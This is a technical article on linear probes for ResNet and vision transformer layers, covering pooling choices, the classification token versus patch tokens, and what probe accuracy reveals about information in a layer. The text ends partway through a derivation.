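# Linear probes on convolutional networks and transformers: pooling, the classification token, and what probe accuracy shows about a layer

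## What a linear probe measures and what each architecture gives it to read

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixels and the last produces a score for each class. The activations in between have no labels, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether a layer encodes the class of the object in the picture.

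A linear probe tests whether a layer encodes a label in a form that a linear classifier can recover. The experimenter freezes the network's weights, runs labelled images through the network, and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to predict the label from those activations alone. If it does well on images it did not train on, researchers call the label linearly decodable from that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing these networks.

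### The probe as a formula

Write h for the vector of activations that the probe receives, d for the length of that vector and D for the number of classes. The probe computes

softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of D × d weights and b a vector of D biases. Each row of W gives one class its score, a weighted sum of the activations. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which yields one probability per class. Training adjusts W and b, and only those, to minimise the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct class, averaged over the training images. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 activations the probe has about two million numbers to fit.

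This fit is a convex problem, so any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. For a single image, the loss is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the scores, minus the score of the correct class. The scores depend linearly on W and b, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, and subtracting a linear term or averaging over images preserves convexity. Two researchers who fit the same probe to the same activations from different starting points will therefore reach the same loss if both train for long enough, which is not guaranteed when training an ordinary neural network.

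The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who compared their probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. They blocked each probe's training signal from flowing back into the network so that the probes would not change what they measured. They also gave the probes no hidden layers, partly because hidden layers would make the training problem non-convex.

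Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two slightly earlier studies, from 2015, that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, to predict grammatical and semantic properties. A probe can test for a property other than the one the network learned to predict. Belinkov gives the example of training a probe to predict parts of speech from a network that judges the sentiment of a text. Alain and Bengio mostly kept to the simplest case for images and probed each layer for the same classes that the network had learned to tell apart.

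### The shapes of the activations

The formula needs one vector per image. The intermediate layers of the two main families of image networks do not supply one.

A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters to a grid of positions. Each filter computes a weighted sum over a small window, using the same weights at every position. The output is another grid, called a feature map, which holds one number per filter at each position. These numbers are called channels. A standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It processes images of 224 by 224 pixels in four main stages. Each stage after the first halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels.

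A transformer carries a list of vectors, called tokens, from layer to layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language to images and introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. One version, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, which makes 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a patch token of 768 numbers, and the network adds a vector to each token to mark the patch's position. The network also places an extra token that does not come from any patch, called the classification token or CLS, at the front of the list.

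The tokens then pass through twelve blocks. In each block, an attention step computes for every token a weighted sum of vectors derived from all the tokens, and a small two-layer network then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token's current vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because of the addition, a step's input and output must have the same size, so the activations keep the same shape from the first block to the last.

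| Layer | Shape | Vectors per image | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first stage | 56 × 56 × 256 | 3,136 | 802,816 |
| ResNet-50, second stage | 28 × 28 × 512 | 784 | 401,408 |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 196 | 200,704 |
| ResNet-50, fourth stage | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 49 | 100,352 |
| ViT-B/16, every block | (196 + 1) × 768 | 197 | 151,296 |

Alain and Bengio list the first stage of ResNet-50 as 28 × 28 × 256, but He and colleagues give its spatial size as 56 × 56 in their architecture table.

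The two kinds of activations are more alike than they look. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares the architectures by treating all the channels at one position of a ResNet feature map as a token. In these terms, the fourth stage of ResNet-50 outputs 49 tokens of 2,048 numbers each. Both networks then produce vectors that each correspond to a position in the image, and the transformer also produces a classification token, which has no position.

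A probe could take all of a layer's activations as one long vector. For the first stage of ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes, it would then need about 803 million weights, roughly thirty times as many as the whole network has. Alain and Bengio had this problem with Inception v3, another convolutional network, where a single probe on an early layer would have taken up a few gigabytes. They also worried that a probe with so many inputs would overfit, which would make its score meaningless.

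The experimenter needs a readout, a rule that reduces the layer to one vector of manageable length. For convolutional networks the usual rule is global average pooling (GAP), which averages the vectors at all positions. GAP reduces the 49 vectors from the fourth stage of ResNet-50 to one vector of 2,048 numbers. The probe in *RePack then Refine* (2025) averages each channel of the frozen feature map over the height and width of the grid, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. For vision transformers the usual rule is to keep the 768 numbers of the classification token and drop the 196 patch tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes the same conventions for the two architectures.

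A probe's input is usually formed the same way as the input to the network's own classifier. ResNet-50 averages its last feature map and passes the result to a linear layer with a softmax. This layer has the same form as a linear probe, but it is trained together with the layers below it. The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues bases its prediction on the final state of the classification token, but an experimenter can also average a transformer's patch tokens, just like a feature map. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) joins the classification token to the average of the patch tokens, which doubles the length of the vector. The same choice arises with language models. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) gave their probe a single word's vector for properties of a word, such as its part of speech, and the average over all words for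 properties of a sentence.

### Information present and information linearly readable

Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell almost continuously from the early layers of ResNet-50 to the late ones. A whole layer cannot contain more information about the class than the layers before it, so the falling error does not show that the network gains such information with depth.

The relevant quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a picture of the savannah either contains a lion or does not, Alain and Bengio point out, there is at most one bit to discover, and all of it is already in the pixels. Let Y be the label, A the activations of one layer and B the activations of the next. The network computes B from A alone. The data processing inequality then states that

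I(Y; B) ≤ I(Y; A)

B is computed from A, so A and B together contain exactly as much information about the label Y as A alone. B alone cannot contain more than the two together, so information about the label can only stay the same or fall from one layer to the next. This holds for both convolutions and transformer blocks, provided that A includes everything the next step uses.

A small example shows how a probe can still improve from one layer to the next. Suppose that a layer consists of two numbers, u and v, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and that the label records whether they are equal. Together they determine the label, so the layer holds one full bit about it. But the four possible cases sit at the corners of a square, with matching labels on opposite corners, so the linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives each answer a probability of one half. Now let the next layer compute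 max(0, u + v) and max(0, −u − v), which are the kind of operation that real networks perform. The two results add up to 2 when u equals v and to 0 when it does not, so a linear probe can predict the label with near certainty. The second layer has lost information about its input, since (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both become (0, 0), but it keeps all the information about the label and puts it in a form that a weighted sum can use.

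Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this difference into a quantity. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors. The V-information that X carries about Y is then the amount by which the best predictor in the family can lower its expected cross-entropy once it has access to X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any member of V achieves, without X in the first term and with X in the second. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only functions of the form softmax(Wh + b), V-information is what a linear probe estimates. In the example above, it rises from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power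 but almost none for anyone else. The layers of a network can create usable information, as decryption does.

Some researchers reject the restriction to linear predictors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that probing should aim at mutual information itself. The cross-entropy of any probe gives a lower bound on it:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy of the probe

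where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activations. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view one should always use the best-performing probe available, however complex. The trouble is where this leads. A language model that gives every sentence its own distinct set of vectors holds exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, and there is nothing left for a probe to discover. Pimentel and colleagues saw this themselves. They concluded that probing may not be well founded, and called for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

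Hewitt and colleagues replied that mutual information was the wrong target and that V-information already supplies the missing definition. They seem to be right about comparing layers, because a quantity that can never rise with depth cannot describe what the later layers contribute. The bound of Pimentel and colleagues is still useful for a narrower purpose, since a probe that predicts well on new images is evidence that the information is present. A linear probe, however, can fail either because the information is missing or because no weighted sum can extract it. Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that some favor minimal probes and others the most expressive ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes no side and separates three questions: whether the information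 is present, whether a linear classifier can decode it, and how complex a decoder it requires.

*i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) also gives direct evidence that probe accuracy can rise while the amount of information stays fixed. It describes a convolutional network built from invertible blocks, so the original image can be computed back from any layer before the final classification step. On ImageNet's validation images, the reconstruction was off by about three parts in a million, close to rounding error. Each of these layers therefore holds as much information about the class as the pixels do. The network classified nearly as well as a ResNet of similar size, with 26.7% of its top guesses wrong against 24.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues then averaged the features at each depth over space and trained a linear support vector machine on them, a linear classifier with a different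 loss function. On 100 ImageNet classes, its accuracy rose steadily with depth, much as it did for an ordinary ResNet, and rose most sharply over the last three layers.

The full feature maps had lost no information, but averaging them discarded some before the classifier received them. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from class information moving into a form that survives averaging, and not only from the classes becoming easier to separate linearly.

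The data processing inequality compares whole layers, and a probe almost never receives a whole layer, so a readout of a late layer can hold more information about the label than the same readout of an early one. The classification token is the extreme case because, before the first block, it is the same learned vector for every image and holds no information about any of them. Everything it holds about an image by the last block has come from the patch tokens through attention.

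## Turning a convolutional feature map into one vector

Flattening a feature map into one long row of numbers discards nothing, but the probe then needs many weights. Even at the last layer of ResNet-50, a probe for 1,000 classes needs about 100 million weights, four times as many as the network itself has. Averaging first reduces this to about 2 million.

The difference is larger at the first stage, where averaging cuts the 803 million weights of the flattened probe to 256,000.

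Researchers also use compromises between the two. They can divide the map into a small grid of cells, average within each cell and flatten the result. They can cut the map into patches, join the vectors inside each patch into one longer vector, and then average over the patches. Or they can pick some of the map's entries at random and use the same entries for every image. The table gives the number of probe parameters for each option with 1,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 biases.

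| Readout | Features, first stage | Weights, first stage | Features, last stage | Weights, last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattening | 802,816 | 803 million | 100,352 | 100 million |
| 1,000 random features | 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Averaging within a 2 × 2 grid | 1,024 | 1 million | 8,192 | 8.2 million |
| Joining patches up to 2,048 channels, then averaging | 2,048 | 2 million | 2,048 | 2 million |
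| Averaging over all positions | 256 | 0.26 million | 2,048 | 2 million |

Alain and Bengio also mention learning a projection from the full map to a smaller space. They think this is probably a worse idea than it sounds, because the projection needs a weight for every pair of input and output features. Reducing the first stage of ResNet-50 to 2,048 features would take 1.6 billion weights, twice as many as the flattened probe that the projection is meant to avoid.

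All of these readouts are linear, since every number they produce is a weighted sum of numbers in the map. A linear probe on any of them is therefore equivalent to a probe on the flattened map whose weights are restricted. Averaging forces each channel to have the same weight at every position, and a grid forces this only within each cell. A random subset sets all the weights to zero except those of the chosen features. The flattened probe could never do worse than the others with unlimited training images, but it often can with a realistic number, because it has many more weights and so overfits more easily.

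### Probing the average and averaging the probes

The restriction that averaging imposes has a useful consequence. Let N be the number of positions and h₁, …, h_N the vectors at those positions. Before the softmax, the probe on the averaged features computes

W((1/N) Σ hᵢ) + b = (1/N) Σ (W hᵢ + b)

Multiplying a sum by W gives the same result as multiplying each term by W and then adding, and the average of N copies of b is b. Applying a linear probe to averaged features therefore gives the same scores as applying it to each position and averaging the results. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) derives the same equality and describes the per-position version as a 1 × 1 convolution followed by averaging. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies it to vision transformers as well, with patch tokens in place of positions.

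The equality holds for scores but not for probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and two positions, with scores of 4 and 0 at the first position and 0 and 2 at the second. The average scores are 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into a probability of 73% for the first class. Taking the softmax at each position first would give that class 98% and 12%, which average to 55%. A position with a large lead for one class therefore influences the probe's output more than it would if the probabilities were averaged.

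Some preprocessing, such as dividing the averaged vector by its own length, also breaks the equality, because that length depends on all the positions together. Standardising each channel with a fixed mean and standard deviation preserves the equality, because the same constants apply at every position.

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this relationship to show which parts of an image contribute to a class. The method applies the classifier's weights for that class to each position in the last feature map before pooling. This gives one number per position, which can be displayed as a heat map called a class activation map. A linear probe trained on averaged features can be used to make the same kind of map without further training.

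Karjauv did this for all classes at once with five networks trained on ImageNet. One of them, a ResNet-50, classified 80.3% of the validation images correctly. The same classifier, applied to each position separately, ranked the correct class first at only 33.7% of the positions that overlapped the object's bounding box. The correct class can therefore have the highest average score even when it doesn't rank first at most positions on the object. This is probably because the highest-scoring wrong class varies between positions, while the correct class scores fairly high at many of them. Averaging can also dilute the evidence for a small object.

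### What the average loses

Shuffling the 49 vectors of the last ResNet-50 map would not change their average, so the probe would receive the same input and give the same answer. Averaging therefore discards any information that lies only in the arrangement of the vectors, such as which of two objects is on the left.

Averaging can also discard information about which attributes belong to which object. Suppose a layer has four channels that respond to red, blue, squares and circles, and an image has two objects at two positions. A red square and a blue circle produce the vectors (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1). A red circle and a blue square produce (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). Both pairs average to (½, ½, ½, ½), so no classifier, linear or not, can distinguish the two images using only the average.

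Flattening keeps the difference, but a linear probe may still be unable to use it. If the two objects can swap places, each pair comes in two arrangements. The flattened vectors of the two arrangements add up to a vector of eight ones for both pairs, so a linear probe's scores for the two arrangements must also have the same total for both pairs. The probe therefore cannot score both arrangements of one pair above a threshold and both arrangements of the other below it.

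A linear probe on averaged features can decode how color and shape are paired only if the network has already combined them at each position, for instance in a channel that responds to red squares and nothing else. The average of that channel is above zero for one pair and zero for the other. A low score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the full map lacks the information. *SpaRRTa* (2026), a benchmark for how well vision models encode spatial relations between objects, notes that global pooling loses local information and so tests probes that select among local features.

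### Position encoded in the channels

An averaged vector can still contain information about location. If the image had no border, moving an object would only move its activations and leave their average unchanged, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. At the border, however, the filter's window extends past the edge of the image, and the network fills in the missing values, usually with zeros. This padding makes the activations near the border different from those in the interior, and each further layer carries the difference inwards. In the late layers, the activations at one position depend on a large part of the image, called the receptive field. A channel can then respond specifically to an object in the upper left corner, for example, and its average will be high wherever in the map the response appears.

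Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) showed in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* that an average can carry a lot of information about location. They placed a small photograph in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to predict the cell. The last convolution had one output channel per cell, and global average pooling turned those channels directly into scores. The network reached 100% accuracy on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 cells. In a second version, they randomly shuffled the channels after pooling and passed them to a linear classifier. Accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%, so the location had mostly been encoded in which channels were active. Shuffling reduced recognition of the photographed object much less, from 82.6% to 73.6% on the 3 × 3 grid.

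They got the same 100% when they filled the border with reflected or repeated values instead of zeros, so zero padding cannot be the only source of the information.

These networks were trained to predict location, which ordinary image classification does not obviously require. In an experiment closer to probing, Islam and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained only a 1 × 1 convolution on its last feature map, followed by averaging. By the equality above, this is exactly a linear probe on averaged features. The probe could also decode location, although the frozen network had not been trained to encode it. Each test image was a single photograph on a black background, and location may be harder to decode from a cluttered scene. Still, a probe's success at predicting position from averaged features is not evidence of a mistake in the pooling.

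### Late layers, early layers and the number of channels

Averaging suits the last layer of a network such as ResNet-50 because the network's own classifier receives nothing else. During training, the loss L depends on the last feature map only through the average h̄. The gradient, which determines how training changes the activations, is therefore the same at every position:

∂L/∂hᵢ = (1/N) ∂L/∂h̄

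When a network averages its final feature map before classifying, training pushes the features at all positions in the same direction, towards an average that separates the classes linearly, which is what a linear probe for the same classes needs. The case for averaging is weaker for AlexNet, an influential convolutional network from 2012, because it passes its whole final map to further layers without averaging it.

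The argument also does not apply to the early layers of ResNet-50. Later convolutions process those maps with 3 × 3 windows that have a separate weight for each position, so they can respond to one edge directly above another. Averaging an early map preserves how much of each kind of edge the image contains but discards how the edges are arranged, which may be what distinguishes a wheel from a window. A low probe score at an early layer could therefore mean either that the layer has not yet computed anything useful about the class or that the useful information was in the arrangement, which averaging discarded.

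Raghu and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors at single positions of a ResNet-50. The probes did poorly in the early layers and much better towards the end, an improvement they linked to the network's training with average pooling. This fits the argument about gradients, but it also has another explanation. A position in an early layer depends on only a small part of the image, so a probe on it would do poorly however the network had been trained.

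Early layers also have fewer channels. After averaging, the four stages of ResNet-50 give the probe 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features. At the first stage, all 1,000 class scores are weighted sums of the same 256 numbers, so the probe has much less freedom to separate the classes than at the last stage. Accuracy that rises with depth might therefore reflect wider layers as well as better features.

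Raghu and colleagues tried to rule this out when they compared ResNets with vision transformers. They cut each early map into patches and flattened each patch, which brought the number of channels close to the final block's. In the second stage of ResNet-50, for example, flattening a 2 × 2 patch joins four vectors of 512 numbers into one of 2,048. They then pooled the map to the spatial size of the last stage. All their probe results use this method, but they report that it improved only very slightly on simple pooling.

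This suggests that the low accuracy of early ResNet layers is not mainly due to the small number of channels. However, the control is weaker than it looks. Pooling over 2 × 2 patches produces four averages for each original channel, each taken over one position, such as the upper left, in every patch. The four sets of positions are interleaved, and neighbouring activations in a feature map tend to be similar, so the four averages will often be almost equal. The probe receives 2,048 numbers but perhaps not much more information than it had with 512. In that case, we would expect only a small improvement, even if 2,048 truly different features would have helped a lot.

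Alain and Bengio pooled each channel of ResNet-50 to a single number, so the size of their probe's input doubled at three points in the network and stayed constant in between. The error on validation images fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the last, a drop of 63 percentage points. If the number of channels were the main cause, the drop should be concentrated at the three doublings. The error went from 88% to 87% at the first doubling, from 76% to 77% at the second, and from 51% to 41% at the third. Together the doublings account for 10 of the 63 points, and even those blocks did more than add channels. The other 53 points came from blocks that left the number of features unchanged. This is better evidence than the patching step that the features themselves improve with depth, at least for features that survive pooling.

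### Readouts in published studies

Researchers who compare layers have often tried to give every probe an input of about the same size. Alain and Bengio did this for Inception v3 by choosing 1,000 random features at each of 17 points in the network. They reported the most success with this approach but admitted that it was unfair, because the probe received a quarter of the features in layers that had only about 4,000, but about 0.2% of the 426,320 features in another layer. They saw no simple fair solution, but pointed out that most of the comparisons were reasonable because 13 of the 17 layers had more than 100,000 features.

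A random subset of activations samples the map thinly. At the first stage of ResNet-50, the probe would receive about four of the 3,136 activations in each of the 256 channels, and these could easily all fall outside the object. At the last stage, it would receive activations from fewer than half of the 2,048 channels. Averaging uses every activation, so it gives a more stable measurement, but it discards the spatial layout. Because Alain and Bengio used random features for one network and pooling for the other, the error rates for the two networks are not directly comparable.

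A different rule developed in work on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without human labels. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) describes a network trained to predict the colors of black-and-white photographs. To test whether it had also learned to distinguish objects, the researchers froze it and trained linear classifiers on each convolutional layer. They average-pooled each layer's feature map over square windows until it had fewer than 10,000 features.

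On ResNet-50, this rule would reduce the four stages to grids of 6 × 6, 4 × 4, 3 × 3 and 2 × 2 positions. The resulting vectors have 9,216, 8,192, 9,216 and 8,192 features, so each probe has 8 to 9 million weights for 1,000 classes. However, the first stage keeps 36 positions and the last only four. That seems sensible if layout matters more in early layers, but a difference in accuracy between two layers may partly come from the difference in spatial detail.

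Any such rule is somewhat arbitrary and may be useful mainly because many people follow it. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) reports linear classifiers on several layers of ResNet-50 and strictly follows a setup from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues to compare its results with those of other methods on the same network.

More recent protocols are simpler. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, studied how well features from different layers transfer to new datasets. They pooled convolutional maps to a 2 × 2 grid and flattened them, which gives four features per channel. For vision transformers, they averaged the patch tokens. The grid preserves some coarse layout and gives every convolutional layer the same spatial resolution. The number of channels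 still varies between layers, so on ResNet-50 the probe's input would grow from 1,024 features at the first stage to 8,192 at the last.

Pooling the last layer to one position is still standard. DINOv3, a family of self-supervised vision models released in August 2025, includes versions built on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. According to Hugging Face's *DINOv3* documentation, these versions represent a whole image by pooling the last feature map over its spatial dimensions. The software can also return the maps of earlier layers, but it doesn't pool them, so anyone who wants to probe them has to choose how to turn them into vectors. In the default configuration, the four stages have 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels. Averaging the first stage would leave a probe for 1,000 classes with only 96 features, so small channel counts are a bigger problem here than in ResNet-50.

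Pooled features also represent convolutional networks in comparisons with transformers. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) tests whether vision transformers suppress small details in X-ray images, and uses a frozen ResNet-50 as a control. The researchers replaced the ResNet's classifier with an identity layer so that the network outputs its 2,048 averaged features, then fitted the same kind of linear probe to these as to the transformers' classification tokens. They present the control as isolating the effect of the architecture, while acknowledging that the length of the vector also differs. The readout differs too, since the ResNet's probe receives an average over all positions while the transformers' probes receive a single token. If the ResNet scores higher on small lesions, the cause could be its convolutions, its longer vector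 or the averaging. Separating these would require a probe on the transformers' averaged patch tokens as well.

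## Choosing between the classification token and the patch tokens in a transformer

On a vision transformer, a linear probe can take the classification token, an average of the patch tokens, or both joined as input. This choice can change the score for the same layer by several points. Which input works better depends largely on how the network was trained, because the architecture treats the classification token almost like any other token.

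### How the classification token fills

Before the first block, the classification token is the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token itself and one for its place in the list. Call this sum c. The first block computes a query q from c, and a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from each token i, including the classification token. All three are linear functions of the tokens after normalisation. The attention step, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues define it, then computes

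aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √m) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √m)

update = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

where m is the length of q. ViT-B/16 does this twelve times in parallel with different linear maps and m = 64, and merges the twelve updates with one more linear map. The block adds the result to c, and its two-layer network then adds a further update.

Because c is the same for every image, q is too, and only the keys and values differ. In the first block, each patch's key and value depend only on that patch's pixels and position, so the first update is a weighted average of local features. From the second block on, the classification token and its query differ between images. The patch tokens have also exchanged information by then, so later updates can draw on combinations of patches, such as a wheel below a window.

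If all the weights aᵢ were equal, the update would be the average of the values, so average pooling is a special case of one attention step. The classification token of ViT-B/16 receives twelve attention updates, with weights that depend on the image from the first block onwards.

### Which tokens the training loss depends on

Dosovitskiy and colleagues took the idea of the classification token from BERT, a language model. The same weight matrices process this token and the patch tokens, so it is the training loss that turns it into a summary of the image. In a supervised vision transformer, the loss L depends only on the final vector of the classification token. If pᵢ is the vector of patch i after the last block, then

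∂L/∂pᵢ = 0

for every patch. Training does shape the patch tokens in earlier blocks, because the classification token attends to them later. But the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on the loss at all.

DINO and its successors use self-distillation, in which two copies of a network process different crops or distortions of the same image. One copy, the student, is trained to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. DINO applies this matching loss to the classification token. *Who Needs Labels?* (Gardès, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adapts a DINOv3 model to new kinds of images with this loss and a second one, iBOT, which applies to the patch tokens.

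Contrastive image-text training, the method behind CLIP, trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors and mismatched pairs do not. The loss uses one vector per image, which models form in different ways. CLIP's vision transformer uses the classification token. *Masked Autoencoding Does Not Help Natural Language Supervision at Scale* (2023) reports that ALIGN, a similar model, averages over positions, and itself compares attention pooling, averaging and taking the maximum. It is worth checking which vector the loss used before probing such a model.

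In a masked autoencoder, the classification token may be only a placeholder. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hid about 75% of an image's patches at random, ran an encoder on the visible ones (49 of 196), and trained a small decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. The encoder usually has a classification token too, but the loss compares pixels, so training affects this token only through other tokens that attend to it. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) therefore examines what such a token represents and whether it is the best summary of an image.

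Walmer, Suri and colleagues compared the classification tokens of six ViT-B/16 models in *Teaching Matters*. To classify an ImageNet photograph without training a probe, they found the 20 training images with the most similar tokens and used those images' labels to assign one. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer.

| Training | Loss on the classification token | Accuracy | Best layer |
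|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | yes | 83.79% | 12 |
| DINO | yes | 76.06% | 12 |
| CLIP | yes | 75.75% | 12 |
| MoCo-v3, contrastive learning on images | yes | 71.59% | 12 |
| MAE, a masked autoencoder | no | 45.19% | 12 |
| BEiT, another masked model | no | 26.84% | 8 |

The supervised model has an advantage because it was trained on these labels. Even excluding it, the gap between models with a loss on the token and those without is large. Yet 45% is far above the 0.1% expected from random vectors, so a placeholder can hold a good deal of information about the class. BEiT peaks early, probably because its last layers predict the masked patches, a task MAE leaves to a separate decoder.

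Nearest neighbours also understate what a linear probe can decode from MAE. Similarity between whole vectors depends on everything they encode, including lighting and layout, while a linear probe can give such features little weight. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the same size of MAE and reached 67.2% with the classification token and 66.1% with the averaged patch tokens. These similar scores fit a smaller observation in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026). In plots of 100 images from ten classes, the classes began to separate around layers 9 and 10 of an MAE encoder, whether the plots used the classification token, the average patch token or even individual patches.

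These models differ in more than the position of the loss. Wu, Wang and Wei (2026) ran a controlled test in *Representation by Design in Generation*, using a transformer that generates images by removing noise. They trained two versions for a million steps, both with a classification token, but added a DINO-like loss on that token in only one.

| Vector given to the linear probe | Without the loss | With the loss |
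|---|---|---|
| Classification token, block 18 | 63.49% | 72.90% |
| Average of patch tokens, block 20 | 60.03% | 70.11% |

This is good evidence that a loss on the classification token improves that token. The loss also improved the patch tokens by about as much, although it was not applied to them. It was applied at block 18, where the patch-average probe gained only about one point, and the ten-point gain appeared at block 20. No gradient from that loss can reach blocks 19 and 20 directly, so its effect on them must be indirect. Block 20 also supplies the targets for a separate loss on patch tokens, which may explain the gain, but Wu and colleagues do not determine the cause.

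A common rule is to probe the tokens that the training loss used. *Learning Sparse Visual Representations via Spatial-Semantic Factorization* (2026) tested this rule on several models and found that it usually gave the best result. The exception was iBOT, whose score depended heavily on its classification token even though its training includes predicting masked patches. MAE's score depended less on the choice. The rule is a reasonable default, but trying both is still worthwhile, since even MAE's placeholder classification token can match the average of its patch tokens.

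### Training with a token or with an average

A vision transformer does not need a classification token to classify well. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a version that averaged the patch tokens and passed the result to a linear classifier, as ResNet does. It did very poorly at first, which they traced to the learning rate rather than to the averaging or the missing token. With a suitable learning rate for each, the two versions performed about equally well. The researchers kept the classification token mainly to stay close to the transformer for text.

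During pre-training, their classifier passed the classification token through a small network with a hidden layer to produce the class scores. A single linear layer replaced this network only during fine-tuning. The pre-training loss therefore did not require the classes to be linearly separable in the token, and a linear probe on such a pre-trained model is simpler than the classifier used in pre-training.

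Raghu and colleagues trained two versions of ViT-B/32 to find out where a transformer holds information about the class. One had a classification token, and the other used average pooling instead. Both cut the image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels. The training settings were the same except that the average-pooling version had a lower initial learning rate of 0.0003. By default, they trained their models on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million labelled images.

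They fit linear probes for the 1,000 ImageNet classes at the output of each block, using ten training images per class. The fitting method was regularised least squares, which has an exact solution, with a target of +1 for the correct class and −1 for the others. On each model, they tried three readouts: the first token, the average of all tokens, and the average of all tokens except the first. The first token is the classification token in the model that has one, and the token for the upper left patch in the other model.

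The two models performed about equally well with their own readouts but differed when they exchanged them. In the model with a classification token, the average did as well as the token through most of the network, but it stopped improving in the last several layers while the token kept improving. In the model with average pooling, a probe on the corner patch did very poorly in the early layers but almost matched the average in the last layer. The corner of a photograph often shows only background, so most of the information about the class in that token must have come from other patches.

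They also trained a separate probe on each token and averaged the accuracies, leaving out the classification token. Probes on the patch tokens did poorly even in the late layers of the model with a classification token, but did well in the late layers of the model with average pooling, much like probes on single positions of the ResNet-50.

One possible explanation is that a loss on the average of the final tokens pushes every one of them towards separating the classes, as in the last feature map of a ResNet, whereas a loss on the classification token gives the final patch tokens no gradient. Averaging the patch tokens is therefore a different test depending on which loss trained the transformer.

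### What the late patch tokens retain

If the patch tokens of the standard model do not move towards the class, they may keep the content of their own patches. Raghu and colleagues tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between two sets of activations for the same images. Let X and Y be matrices with one row per image, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K measures how similar two images are according to X, and L does the same for Y. Then

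CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC(K, L) centres both tables, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products, apart from a constant factor. A value of 1 means that the two representations agree on which images are alike, up to a change of scale.

"Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?" compared individual tokens from the last block with the pixels of each input patch. In the model with a classification token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. The ResNet's positions matched their part of the image much less clearly, and the match was also less clear in a transformer trained with average pooling. This supports the view that probes on late patch tokens do poorly because those tokens remain local when the loss is computed from a separate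 classification token.

Skip connections, the additions that make up the residual stream, help preserve this local content. For every token in a ViT-B/16, Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector entering each step by the length of the update the step adds. A high ratio means that the step changes the token little. In the first half of the network, the ratio was high for the classification token and lower for the patch tokens, and in the second half this was reversed. The patch tokens therefore change most in the early blocks and the classification token in the late ones, which fits the classification token's lead over the average in the last several layers.

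However, a high ratio does not mean that the classification token is empty. Early on, it consists of the constant c and a part δ that depends on the image. A linear probe computes

W(c + δ) + b = Wδ + (Wc + b)

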